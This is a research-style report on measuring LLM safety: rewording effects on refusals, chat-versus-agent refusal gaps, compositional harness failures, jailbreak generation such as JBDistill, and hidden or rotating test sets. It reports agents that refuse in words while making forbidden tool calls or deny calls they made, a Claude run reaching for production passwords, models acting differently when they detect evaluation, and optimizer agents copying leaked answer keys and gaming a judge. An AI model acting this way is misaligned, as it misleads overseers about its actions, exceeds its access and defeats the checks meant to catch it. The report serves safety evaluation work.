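Five models released in 2024 and 2025 received identical texts, and another model judged whether each reply refused and whether it gave useful help with the harm. Averaged over the five models, the refusal rate was 81.7% for the original requests, 80.9% for the paraphrases, and lowest for the Chinese translations, at 75.2%. Harmful answers did not become more common on average, with a rate of 12.4% for the original wording and between 7.9% and 12.5% for the other four versions.

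A lower refusal rate sometimes came with fewer harmful answers. When the requests were in Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 58.6%, but its rate of harmful answers also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%. More of its replies neither refused nor gave useful help. One possible reason is that Zhou and colleagues cut off every reply at 256 tokens, which may have removed some harmful details. A developer who tracked only one of these rates would have missed either the serious regression in refusals or the improvement in harmful answers.

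These averages hide many individual requests for which the wording changed whether the answer was harmful. The next table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to the original wording, to the wording that did worst overall, and to at least one of the five wordings. The last column gives the percentage of all 370 requests that got a safe answer in the original wording but a harmful one in another.

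| | Original wording | Worst single wording | Any of the five | Newly unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

No type of rewording was the most dangerous for every model. Six of the 20 comparisons between a rewording and the original showed a statistically significant change, and most of those were improvements. Different requests failed in different wordings. On average, testing one wording revealed 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five, and testing three revealed 85%. A sixth wording would probably have exposed more failures, so these percentages apply only to this set.

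A safety regression suite consists mostly of requests that the system already handles safely, so the failure rate among those requests matters most. In Zhou and colleagues' data, between 6% and 15% of the requests that a model handled safely in the original wording failed in at least one other version. At those rates, a system that passes all 50 requests in a suite would fail about three to eight of them when they are reworded in at least one of these four ways. No optimizer had tuned anything to the original wordings, so even a seed prompt would show this kind of loss.

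Simple paraphrasing changed the refusal rate by less than 1 point on average, and by at most 2.4 points for any of the five models, which gives a second baseline. If an optimized prompt's refusal rate fell by 10 points on similar paraphrases and the seed prompt's did not, narrow rules or lucky selection would be a more likely cause than ordinary sensitivity to wording.

### How much of the instability is real?

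To measure random variation between runs, Zhou and colleagues repeated the original requests five times with two of the models. The text of the replies often changed, but no request that had received a safe reply later received an unsafe one. However, they used the minimum randomness setting, and deployed systems often use a higher one.

Rewording can also change what a request asks for. The judge found that the paraphrases and the two partly or fully Chinese versions kept the original aim in 92% to 94% of cases, but the indirect questions did so in only 82%. Some of the indirect versions had become abstract questions that a model could answer safely. Leaving out the altered requests barely changed the main result. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requests that failed in at least one version fell from 27.8% to 25.9%.

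Errors by the judge are a more serious concern. A request counts as newly unsafe if the judge marks any of its four rewordings as unsafe, so wrongly marking 1% of safe replies as unsafe could inflate an effect by as much as 4 points. The measured effects are 5 to 13 points. Repeating the original wording doesn't rule out this problem, because the judge may make mistakes only on certain phrasings. A person who labeled 185 of the replies mostly agreed with the judge, including on replies to the Chinese versions, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the effects entirely.

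Automatic judges can be sensitive to wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) gave the guardrail Llama Guard 3 differently worded refusals, such as a plain apology or a suggestion to change the subject. The average safety score stayed above 0.95 out of 1 for every wording, but rewording an individual refusal shifted its score by as much as 0.99, enough to turn a confident "safe" into a confident "unsafe". The experiment varied the answers, not the requests, but this kind of error would look like a change in the model's behaviour.

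Rewording can also change whether a model refuses a harmless request. Zhou and colleagues applied the same rewordings to 250 harmless prompts that sound risky, and 6% to 18% of them got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in another. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied only harmless requests, using about 10,000 prompts in groups of paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same number of prompts, 499 and 500, but Mistral's refusals were much less predictable. By the study's measure of inconsistency, 41% of them strongly contradicted its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

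### When the published wording does worse

One study suggests that contamination might make a model look less safe on familiar tests, the opposite of what would normally be expected. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, from the newsletter aithos, used a scenario from a November 2023 paper in which an assistant can take part in insider trading. It compared the published text with 200 rewordings, split equally among much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer versions. Each model received every version 100 times.

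Qwen 3 carried out the insider trading in about 31% of runs with the scenario's published text, but almost never with much shorter or much longer versions. Llama 3.3 did so in more than 85% of runs with the published text, often with longer versions, and almost never with much shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. aithos suggests that the scenario was in the training data for Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, and that they learned a narrow tendency to go along with it.

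The study doesn't establish that explanation. Claude Haiku 3 also failed more often near the published wording, and aithos says that this model should not have had access to the text. A simpler explanation may be that researchers are more likely to publish scenarios that make models misbehave. The exact wording of a published scenario may therefore be unusually effective, and changing it would weaken the scenario whether or not a model had seen it. The 100 repetitions measure each version precisely, but they all concern a single scenario. A stronger test would compare published scenarios with unpublished ones that had been equally effective on older models.

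This kind of selection matters for safety regression suites because developers often build them from past failures. A suite of requests that once got through may be harder for the seed prompt than its source is, which would make the seed's inflation negative. After optimization, the suite may instead be easier than its source.

### Does one benchmark predict another?

Results on benchmarks that cover similar kinds of harm seem to predict one another fairly well. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested open-weight models on several public benchmarks. OR-Bench and XSTest contain harmful requests alongside harmless ones that look risky, while ToxiGen focuses on hate speech about particular groups. Across the models, the rate of harmful answers on OR-Bench had a correlation of about 0.85 with the rate on XSTest, but only about 0.39 with the rate on ToxiGen. The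 first figure falls to about 0.72 when one model with very high rates is excluded.

A good score on one kind of harm can mislead developers about another. DeepSeek-R1-32B and Falcon3-7B both gave harmful answers to 0.01% of the harmful prompts in ToxiGen, a hate-speech suite. On OR-Bench, DeepSeek's rate was 15.69% and Falcon's was zero. A developer who tested only on ToxiGen would have seen no difference between them.

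Frequent refusal of harmless prompts did not indicate that a model was safe, either. Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.03 between wrongly refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones.

Some of these figures depend on the judge. When Al Hasan and Biswas compared two language-model judges, the judges' estimates of wrongful refusal had a correlation of 0.99, but their estimates of harmful compliance had a correlation of only 0.36. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge's estimate of harmful compliance was 1.12% and the other's was 0.11%. The judges disagreed most about replies that combined a warning with partial help. Scoring two request sets with different judges could easily produce a gap unrelated to the requests.

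Safety scores partly reflect how strictly a model refuses in general. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that this strictness is one of three factors that together explain most of the differences among 192 models on eight benchmarks. Another of the three, contextual harm, is separate from strictness, so a high refusal rate on plain requests can't be expected to predict all of a model's other safety results.

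### New attack styles

Developers can no longer learn much about many models from plain requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page lists the benchmark's 400 harmful requests as saturated, which usually means scores are too high to separate the better models. The page's data come from giving the requests directly to 81 models. The original HarmBench also tried 16 attack methods on each request, so the direct version omits much of what made the test difficult.

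In December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched an index of public and adversarial tests. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes four public evaluations and a fifth, developed by the company, that tests whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. The score combines refusal of harmful requests with willingness to answer harmless ones about the same type of harm, giving more weight to refusal.

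A combined score like this can hide a weakness to attacks, since a model could do very well on the public parts and poorly on the adversarial one. Comparing each model's scores on the separate parts is more informative, but it doesn't isolate the effect of attack style because the parts contain different requests. A direct test would give the model the same harmful requests with and without each attack. Differences between models may also come from filters, because Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, which may include separate filters, but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. To measure what a system prompt contributes, a developer would have to keep the filters the same.

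Some recent models do well even on attacks they are unlikely to have seen. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. In November 2026 it reported that individual attack attempts seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. These results show that a large failure rate on private items isn't inevitable, but they don't measure whether models do worse on private items than on public ones, because there is no matching public set. A persistent attacker could still succeed against either model. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% after 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon.

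The effort an attacker needs can differ greatly between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that of four leading models tested under identical conditions, two withstood the attacks and the other two could each be broken for less than $300. Repeated refinement also exposes failures that a static list misses. Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, where they refined system prompts instead of users' requests.

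A model may also recognize a familiar test and behave better in it than elsewhere. This would produce a gap between familiar and new tests even if its safety rules were general. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say safety scores are hard to trust partly because models can change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation.

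## Does refusal in chat carry over to agents that use tools?

Refusal in chat only partly carries over to tool use. In tests of five open-weight models, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call once it had tools. All the evidence here comes from safety tests, and none of the studies optimized a prompt on chat requests and then tested it on agentic variants. SHE did well on AgentHarm, but it used agents throughout its search. So, as with rewording, even an unoptimized seed prompt would face this drop.

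### What a chat suite leaves out

The judge in a chat suite reads only the reply. An agent can also do harm through an action that its reply doesn't mention, perhaps after many harmless steps.

Putting a harmful request in an agent's format can make a model less likely to refuse it. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the same harmful requests in a chat format and in an agent format, which added a role, instructions for using tools, and descriptions of the available tools. The refusal rate was 58% in the chat format and 3% in the agent format.

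Pan and colleagues traced most of the loss to the tool descriptions. They computed a refusal score from the model's internal activity and measured how often a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one. This happened 93% of the time in chat and 74% with the full agent input. Rewriting the tool descriptions as ordinary text, instead of the usual structured code, raised the rate to 89%. Lengthening the chat input to match the agent input had little effect. A chat suite can't reveal this weakness because it contains no tool descriptions.

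In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in 11 models that accept images. They gave the models the same harmful requests with and without tools for examining the picture. Failures to refuse were more common with tools in every model. The average increase was 5.7 points, ranging from 2.3 for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

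Among requests that a model had refused when it had no tools, failures were close to zero when it called no tool and rose with the number of calls. This doesn't prove that longer tasks weaken refusal, because a model that decides to refuse at once has little reason to call a tool. Repeating the original request just before the final answer was a more direct test, and it made every model refuse more often. The request may lose influence as tool results accumulate, but repeating it might also increase refusals in chat.

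### Refusing in words while making the call

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether agents' words match their actions. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, acted as workplace assistants in six fields: drug trials, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had seven harmful scenarios, such as a direct request for restricted records, a false claim of authority or an invented emergency. The simulated tools returned made-up data. The study collected 17,420 usable runs in February 2026, and 13,533 of them involved harmful requests.

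Fixed rules flagged the forbidden calls, so the result didn't depend on a language-model judge. In four fields, any call to a tool with access to sensitive data was forbidden. In the other two, the rules also checked what the agent asked for, so a request for patient records was forbidden but a request for a summary of side effects was not. Separate rules looked for refusal phrases in the agent's final message. Cartagena and Teixeira counted a run as a mismatch if the agent made a forbidden call but its final message contained a refusal and revealed no personal data.

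Even under a system prompt that stressed safety, 219 of the harmful runs, or about 5%, were mismatches. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call matters more for a suite that checks only text. Under the safety prompt, that share ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, it reached 79.3% for GPT-5.2, or 211 of 266 refusals.

The forbidden calls came before the final message, so some agents may have retrieved the data, recognized the problem and withheld the result. Withholding the data is better than passing it on, but stopping after a payment or deletion would be too late. The system prompts may also have encouraged calls, because every one explained what to do if a tool call was denied, which implies that something else would block improper calls. In one run, Claude recognized a jailbreak, reasoned that the access controls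 would handle it, and then tried to read four production passwords and keys.

The three system prompts differed only in a short passage at the end. The table shows the share of harmful runs in which the agent made no forbidden call.

| | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
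| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

A few sentences moved these rates by 21 to 57 points, so a prompt optimizer could greatly improve or worsen tool calls. If the suite contains only chat requests, the search has no information about that effect.

Much of the improvement came from agents making no tool calls. For GPT-5.2, the safety prompt raised the share of runs without any tool call from 22% to 67%. In the remaining runs, the share without a forbidden call rose only from 11% to 15%. Making no call is a good response to a harmful request, but the safety prompt may have discouraged useful calls as well. The benchmark's legitimate tasks can't show whether it did, because they test whether the rules wrongly flag permitted calls, not whether the agent finishes the work. A test suite for agents therefore needs harmless tasks that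 are scored on whether the agent completes them.

### The same request in chat and with tools

Cartagena and Teixeira compared words and actions within a single run. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) instead asked what a model that refuses a request in chat does with a matching request when it has tools. This is closer to the question facing a developer with a chat suite.

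They wrote 2,304 prompts, half of them harmful, covering finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, a normal request with tools available, and a request that added pressure or a jailbreak, also with tools available. This gave 384 matched sets of harmful prompts, which they tried on five open-weight models. They used fixed rules to check the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected health data or filling in an approval field with "skip_approval".

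Their main measure is conditioned divergence:

conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call ÷ all requests refused in chat.

An invented example with 100 harmful requests shows why the denominator matters:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in chat | 70 | 70 |
| Unsafe calls with tools | 30 | 30 |
| Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat | 0 | 21 |
| Conditioned divergence | 0% | 30% |

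Both models fail on 30 requests in chat and 30 with tools, so comparing totals shows no loss. Model A fails on the same 30 requests in both settings, while model B passes the chat test on 21 of the 30 requests that lead it to make unsafe tool calls. Conditioned divergence is therefore the better guide to how often a model fails with tools on requests it passed in chat.

The next table gives the results for the normal tool prompts. The last column follows from the published rates.

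| | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls among requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Refusal in chat was somewhat predictive, since every model made unsafe calls less often on the requests it had refused. Llama's rate was less than half as high on those requests, but Qwen's was only 10 percentage points lower. At the rates for refused requests, a model that refused all 50 requests in a chat suite would still make unsafe calls on about 5 to 26 of the tool versions.

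A model's overall refusal rate can indirectly affect conditioned divergence, although Gupta and colleagues argue that it can't. A model that refuses only the most blatant requests is measured on an easier set. Low divergence can also reflect little use of tools. Command-R called a tool on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Some of the divergence may come from rewording rather than from the tools themselves, because the tool versions named particular tools and the chat versions did not. Added pressure can't be the main explanation, since it increased divergence for Qwen and Mistral, left it unchanged for Llama and Command-R, and slightly reduced it for Gemma.

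A safety prompt reduced the divergence for all five models compared with a neutral prompt, but by different amounts. The divergence fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 63% to 39% for Qwen, and only from 25% to 23% for Mistral. A prompt that works on one model may therefore need to be tested again on another.

Gupta and colleagues also found cases in which the written answer denied the action. When asked to open a restricted legal file, Gemma replied that it had only simulated the tool call and would not execute it, but the log contained a call requesting the privileged file. The call may have been only an illustration, but an agent that runs every call its model produces would have retrieved the file.

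In four of the five models, the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were available, as in Pan and colleagues' study. Restoring the signal to its chat level stopped 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly by preventing the model from calling any tool. A weaker refusal signal therefore explains only part of the problem.

### When text refusals do carry over

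Training a model to refuse in writing can also reduce its harmful tool calls. The evidence comes from *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), which gave seven open-weight models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page and a tool that could fetch it. The models called the tool on 8% to 90% of the harmful requests and on at least 95% of requests to summarize the same pages. In 33.6% of the harmful calls, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn.

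Nawal and colleagues then trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers. The training data contained no tools, and none of its harmful requests appeared in the test. Three models made far fewer harmful calls and still made nearly all the harmless ones:

| | Calls on harmful requests, before → after | Calls on harmless requests after training |
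|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 95.9% |

In these models, learning to refuse in text also changed whether they acted, so the two are probably not entirely separate. The other four runs were less successful. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also dropped to 80.7% on harmless ones. Two models stopped using the tool altogether, and Qwen2.5-7B began calling it on almost every harmful request. Each model had only one training run, so a different random seed or training recipe might change which ones succeeded.

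That result concerns retraining, and a system prompt may not have the same effect. When Nawal and colleagues instead added a safety warning to the system prompt and discouraged unsafe calls in the tool's description, the average rate of harmful calls across six models fell from 57.4% to 43.2%. The effect ranged from a 35.8-point reduction to a 2.4-point increase.

A developer has to score both the action and the answer, because counting tool calls alone can also be misleading. Mistral-7B called the tool on just 7.8% of harmful requests, but it often gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge instead, and 67.2% of all its responses were harmful. On average, about a quarter of the calls led to an answer that the judge considered harmless. Fetching a page is also less serious than sending money or deleting files.

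Refusal in chat and refusal in agents can also change separately between versions of a model. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 handled potentially harmful requests about as well as Sonnet 4.6 overall, but as a coding agent it refused malicious requests much more reliably and also refused more harmless coding requests. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again evaluated malicious use of agents separately from harmful chat requests.

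### Edits that are safe alone but unsafe together

An agent's behaviour depends on its whole harness, so an edit that passes every test can become unsafe when combined with another. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two edits. One adds Bob to a group of people who may use the listed bank accounts. The other adds a new account to the list, which is stored in memory. Neither edit alone lets Bob use the new account, but together they do.

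Zhang and colleagues tested whether two edits to an agent that are each safe alone can cause a safety violation together. They used existing methods to generate edits to the agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, with GEPA writing the prompt edits. None of the edits was meant as an attack. For each pair, they ran the agent on a task with neither edit, with each edit alone, and with both. A pair was eligible only if the agent was safe with neither edit and with each edit alone, and could still do the task with each edit alone. They counted a failure when a safety violation appeared only with both edits.

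| | Combinations tested | Eligible | Unsafe only together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

These percentages are poor estimates of how often such failures occur in deployed systems, and Zhang and colleagues don't present them as such. On Agent-SafetyBench, only 11 of the 182 combinations were eligible, and two failures in 11 are compatible with a true rate from 2% to 52%. The AgentDojo combinations all come from variants of one refund task, with nine prompt edits, one memory edit and one new tool, so the 22 failures may reflect only a few distinct interactions. Agent Security Bench covers a wider range of tasks and gave a much lower rate.

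Chance could explain some of the failures. If an agent had a 2% risk of a violation in every configuration, about 2% of eligible pairs would fail only in the fourth, even if the edits didn't interact. Zhang and colleagues checked the tool calls and their results for evidence that the combination had caused each violation, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Repeating each configuration would be a stronger check.

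Testing every pair of edits would still miss some failures. Zhang and colleagues found 18 more failures in combinations of three edits where each edit and each pair had passed. Fifteen came from 138 eligible triples on AgentDojo and three from 578 on Agent Security Bench.

If a developer tests each edit separately against the original harness and then merges those that pass, the suite never tests the merged harness that is deployed. The developer can address this by rerunning the suite after merging. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, SHE's method of re-evaluating the whole harness reduced the 43 pairwise failures to 12. The remaining 12 may have survived because a test exposes an interaction between two edits only if its task involves both. For instance, a stored memory may affect only the tasks for which the agent retrieves it.

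The number of combinations to test grows quickly. With ten versions or entries in each of three components, there are 1,300 ways to combine items from at least two components, and one new memory adds another 120. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that predicts which groups of items might interact. When all the items in a predicted group are active, the monitor checks the action before it takes effect. It checked only 20% to 34% of actions, and three of the 43 failures remained, compared with one when every action was checked.

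An optimized prompt's passing score applies only to the memory, rules and tools the agent had during the test. Adding a tool later can make the agent unsafe even if the prompt text stays the same.

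## How should safety requests be split, kept hidden and rotated?

Developers should split safety requests by group, so that no version of a held-out request is used in the search. They should replace the held-out requests over time, and hide them and the detailed results from everyone who writes or chooses prompts. Much of the evidence on hiding, generating and calibrating requests comes from safety tests, but the best-documented frozen split comes from contract review. None of these studies compared splits for a prompt optimizer working on harmful requests.

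### What to split by

In a hypothetical example, a suite of 400 requests covers 100 harmful aims, ten in each of ten harm categories. Each aim appears in four forms: a direct request, a role-play, a translation and a task for an agent with tools. Two teams wrote 50 aims each.

If the developer holds out 100 requests at random, about 98 or 99 of them will share an aim with a request in the search. A narrow rule about that aim could raise both scores, so the held-out score would miss the overfitting. Other splits test more:

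| Held-out requests | Number | What a lasting gain over the seed prompt can show |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 100 | The prompt handles other versions of requests in the search |
| 25 aims in all four forms | 100 | It handles new aims in familiar categories and forms |
| Two harm categories | 80 | Its rules extend to kinds of harm missing from the search |
| Everything from one team | 200 | Its rules don't depend on the other team's topics and style |
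| All translations | 100 | Its rules work against a new attack family, for familiar aims |
| All tool tasks | 100 | Refusal carries over from chat to tool use, for familiar aims |

If a prompt passes or fails all four forms of an aim together, 100 requests about 25 aims provide only 25 independent results. A perfect score would then give a 95% upper bound of 11.3% on the failure rate, instead of 3.0%.

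A developer can combine several of these splits by holding out 25 aims along with every translation and tool task:

| | Direct requests and role-plays | Translations | Tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 familiar aims | 150, used in the search | 75 | 75 |
| 25 new aims | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The rules probably fit particular aims too closely if the gain over the seed shrinks on new aims in familiar forms, and they probably depend on the form if it shrinks on familiar aims in new forms. Only 150 requests remain for the feedback and selection sets, which makes the search smaller. The developer should divide those requests by aim as well. With 25 requests per group, a refusal rate near 90% has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the groups can reveal only large differences.

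Holding out a whole category, such as chemical weapons, also means the optimizer may never write a rule about it. The developer could instead run the search five times, leaving out a different pair of categories each time, and then run it once more with everything included. The first five runs estimate how well the search procedure handles unfamiliar harms. The last run produces the prompt to deploy, although that prompt will not have been tested on a new category.

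Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, tried a split by source on an ordinary task, fixing software bugs. Their search used 20 tasks from one project, 12 for development and 8 for validation. They then tested the resulting harness on 20 more tasks from that project and 20 from another. A harness built through small, checked edits solved eight tasks in each group, while the starting harness solved two from the original project and none from the new one. The gain was no smaller on the new project, although a moderate loss could easily go undetected in groups of 20. During the search, the program rejected one edit that greatly improved the development score because it lowered the validation score and exceeded the cost limit.

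The paper, published in November 2026, proposes reporting standards for this kind of work. Researchers should use separate search, validation and test sets, ideally from different benchmarks, and report gains over exactly the same starting harness on both familiar and new kinds of task. They should report the computing used for the search separately from the computing needed to run the result, and compare the search with using the same amount of computing for repeated attempts by the starting harness. They should also test at least two model families or sizes, and switch off the new components one at a time to see which ones help. Shah and Kathrotia wrote these standards for agents in general, but the rule about the starting harness matters especially for safety, where a hand-written seed can account for most of the improvement.

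### What to hide

The people and programs that write prompts should not see the hidden requests, transcripts of the model's replies, or results for individual items. A reply often repeats the request or makes it easy to guess. A list of passes and failures can also reveal a lot over several rounds. For example, if hidden item 37 starts passing just after someone adds a rule about phishing, that item is probably about phishing.

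*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a frozen holdout that follows these rules, though the task was contract review rather than refusal. A program runs the starting prompt on the whole suite, divides the cases into training and held-out sets with the same pass rate, and never changes the division. The models that diagnose failures and write edits are given only the training cases. After each round, the program releases only the overall pass rate for the held-out cases.

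An edit stays if the training pass rate does not fall. The held-out score is used only to trigger a warning when the training score rises and the held-out score does not. Using held-out scores to choose the best round would turn the held-out cases into a selection set, and even checking the scores occasionally makes those cases somewhat less independent.

On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases (a net gain of nine cases) and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases (a net gain of two). Wahi considers such a close match unlikely to be a coincidence. But if only two held-out results changed, both would improve by chance one time in four. The result is consistent with full generalization or with a much smaller real gain.

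Wahi is more cautious about the other holdouts, which had four to eight cases. In these, one case changes the score by 12 to 25 points, so they can detect little except a gross failure. For suites with fewer than 20 cases, Wahi uses no holdout. Small holdouts have the same limits when testing refusal. A prompt that fails on 10% of harmful requests has a 43% chance of a perfect score on eight of them, a 14% chance on 19 and about a 0.003% chance on 100.

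Hidden answers can leak through the test system. In an early version of Wahi's system, agents found old result files in their workspace and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in one suite, but only 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools. A faulty case had revealed the copying. Its answer key listed an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation, and the agents reported that violation, which no honest reviewer would have done.

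Wahi now plants impossible cases, called canaries. In a safety suite, a canary could be a request for a soup recipe that the hidden answer key marks as harmful. If a system refuses it, the key has probably leaked, unless the system refuses almost everything. The developer would exclude the canary from the refusal rate and from the feedback set, where an optimizer could learn to refuse it without a leak.

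A hidden set can't correct a flawed judge. In another of Wahi's searches, the optimizer learned to fill explanations with terms that raised the judge's scores. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. A second judge or a person should therefore grade a sample of the hidden results.

### Private pools and scheduled replacement

Some organizations maintain more hidden requests than most developers could. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, which covers 12 categories of hazard. For each language, it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts for the official test. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers produced more than twice the required number of prompts, which MLCommons then divided between the two sets. Developers can tune their systems on the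 practice prompts without exposing the official ones.

Because both sets come from the same suppliers, the difference between a system's practice and official scores would directly measure inflation. Outsiders usually can't calculate it because MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results, including practice scores. The rule stops companies from advertising a score on prompts they may have tuned for, but it also hides evidence of how much the tuning inflated that score.

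Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private and gets new attacks from public competitions. It has held 19 since September 2024. In the latest, from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the models' safeguards, and 2.8% succeeded. Competitions can supply techniques that the developer's own team would not have thought of. The developer still has to decide when to retire old private items, and Gray Swan's tracker gives no replacement schedule.

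The best evidence on how benchmarks age comes from ordinary tasks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks by comparing the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the expected error in that gap. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of the 60. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in an analysis of many factors together.

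Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the measure of saturation depends on expected error, which is smaller on a larger test. But the smaller error also lets a larger test distinguish models or prompts with closer scores.

Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and they conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show whether secrecy helps. They recommend regular updates, rotating hidden subsets, and rules set in advance for revising or retiring a test. Their study did not compare benchmarks with and without such updates, so it can't show how often a developer should replace items.

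Saturation is a different problem from overfitting. Saturation matters in a safety regression suite only if the developer also uses the suite to choose between prompts or to estimate how often the system will refuse new requests.

### Generating new requests

Writing hundreds of new requests by hand is slow, so several researchers have automated the work. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, introduced a method called JBDistill for producing safety tests that developers can renew. In its single-turn version, it works as follows:

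1. It takes 200 harmful aims from HarmBench.
2. Four existing attack programs turn each aim into jailbreak prompts, using four small open-weight models as targets.
3. It counts how many of those four models each prompt breaks.
4. It keeps the 500 prompts that break the most models.

On ten models not used in the construction, the selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for random prompts from the same pool and 18.4% for HarmBench's original requests. In a wider test on 13 new models, ten were more vulnerable than the average of the four models used in the construction. Attacks that break several models therefore tend to work on others, though not on all. The prompts succeeded only 7.0% of the time on one version of Llama 3 trained to resist jailbreaks.

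To test whether JBDistill's prompts could be renewed, the researchers built a second set with none of the original 500 prompts. The same model was safer on both sets in 41 of 45 pairs. This supports using new sets to rank models, but it doesn't show that a 10% attack success rate on one set means the same as 10% on the other. Because JBDistill keeps the most successful attacks, its scores also can't be used to estimate how often a system refuses harmful requests in general.

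Rerunning JBDistill with the same 200 aims produces new attack prompts but covers no new harms. The developer of a prompt optimizer could get a stronger test by holding out some aims and some attack programs. For example, two programs could write attacks for the search and the other two for the final test.

Generated items can contain mistakes. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used language models to alter questions and documents so that the questions no longer had a reliable answer. The benchmark tests whether a model declines to answer such questions, not whether it refuses harmful requests. On one of its two datasets, models approved 91.0% of their own items but only 82.1% of items from other models, so the researchers kept an item only if every model approved it. A human expert still rejected about 7% of a sample from one dataset and 12% from the other. In a safety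 suite, a faulty rewording might make a harmful request harmless. If this happened to 10% of the items, a perfect system would appear to refuse only 90% of harmful requests.

Muhamed and colleagues also compare the reliability of fixed and fresh tests mathematically. Suppose the true score may have drifted by up to Δ since a fixed test of n items was new. The probability that the test is ever wrong by more than ε is at most

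2 exp[−2n(ε − Δ)²],

provided that Δ is smaller than ε. With m fresh items in each of T rounds, the corresponding limit is

T × 2 exp(−2mε²).

With 400 fixed items and a tolerance of 10 points, the limit is 0.07% without drift and 27% with 5 points of drift. Drawing 400 fresh items in each of ten rounds keeps the limit at 0.7% but uses 4,000 items. Spreading 400 items over the ten rounds leaves 40 per round, which is too few for the formula to guarantee anything.

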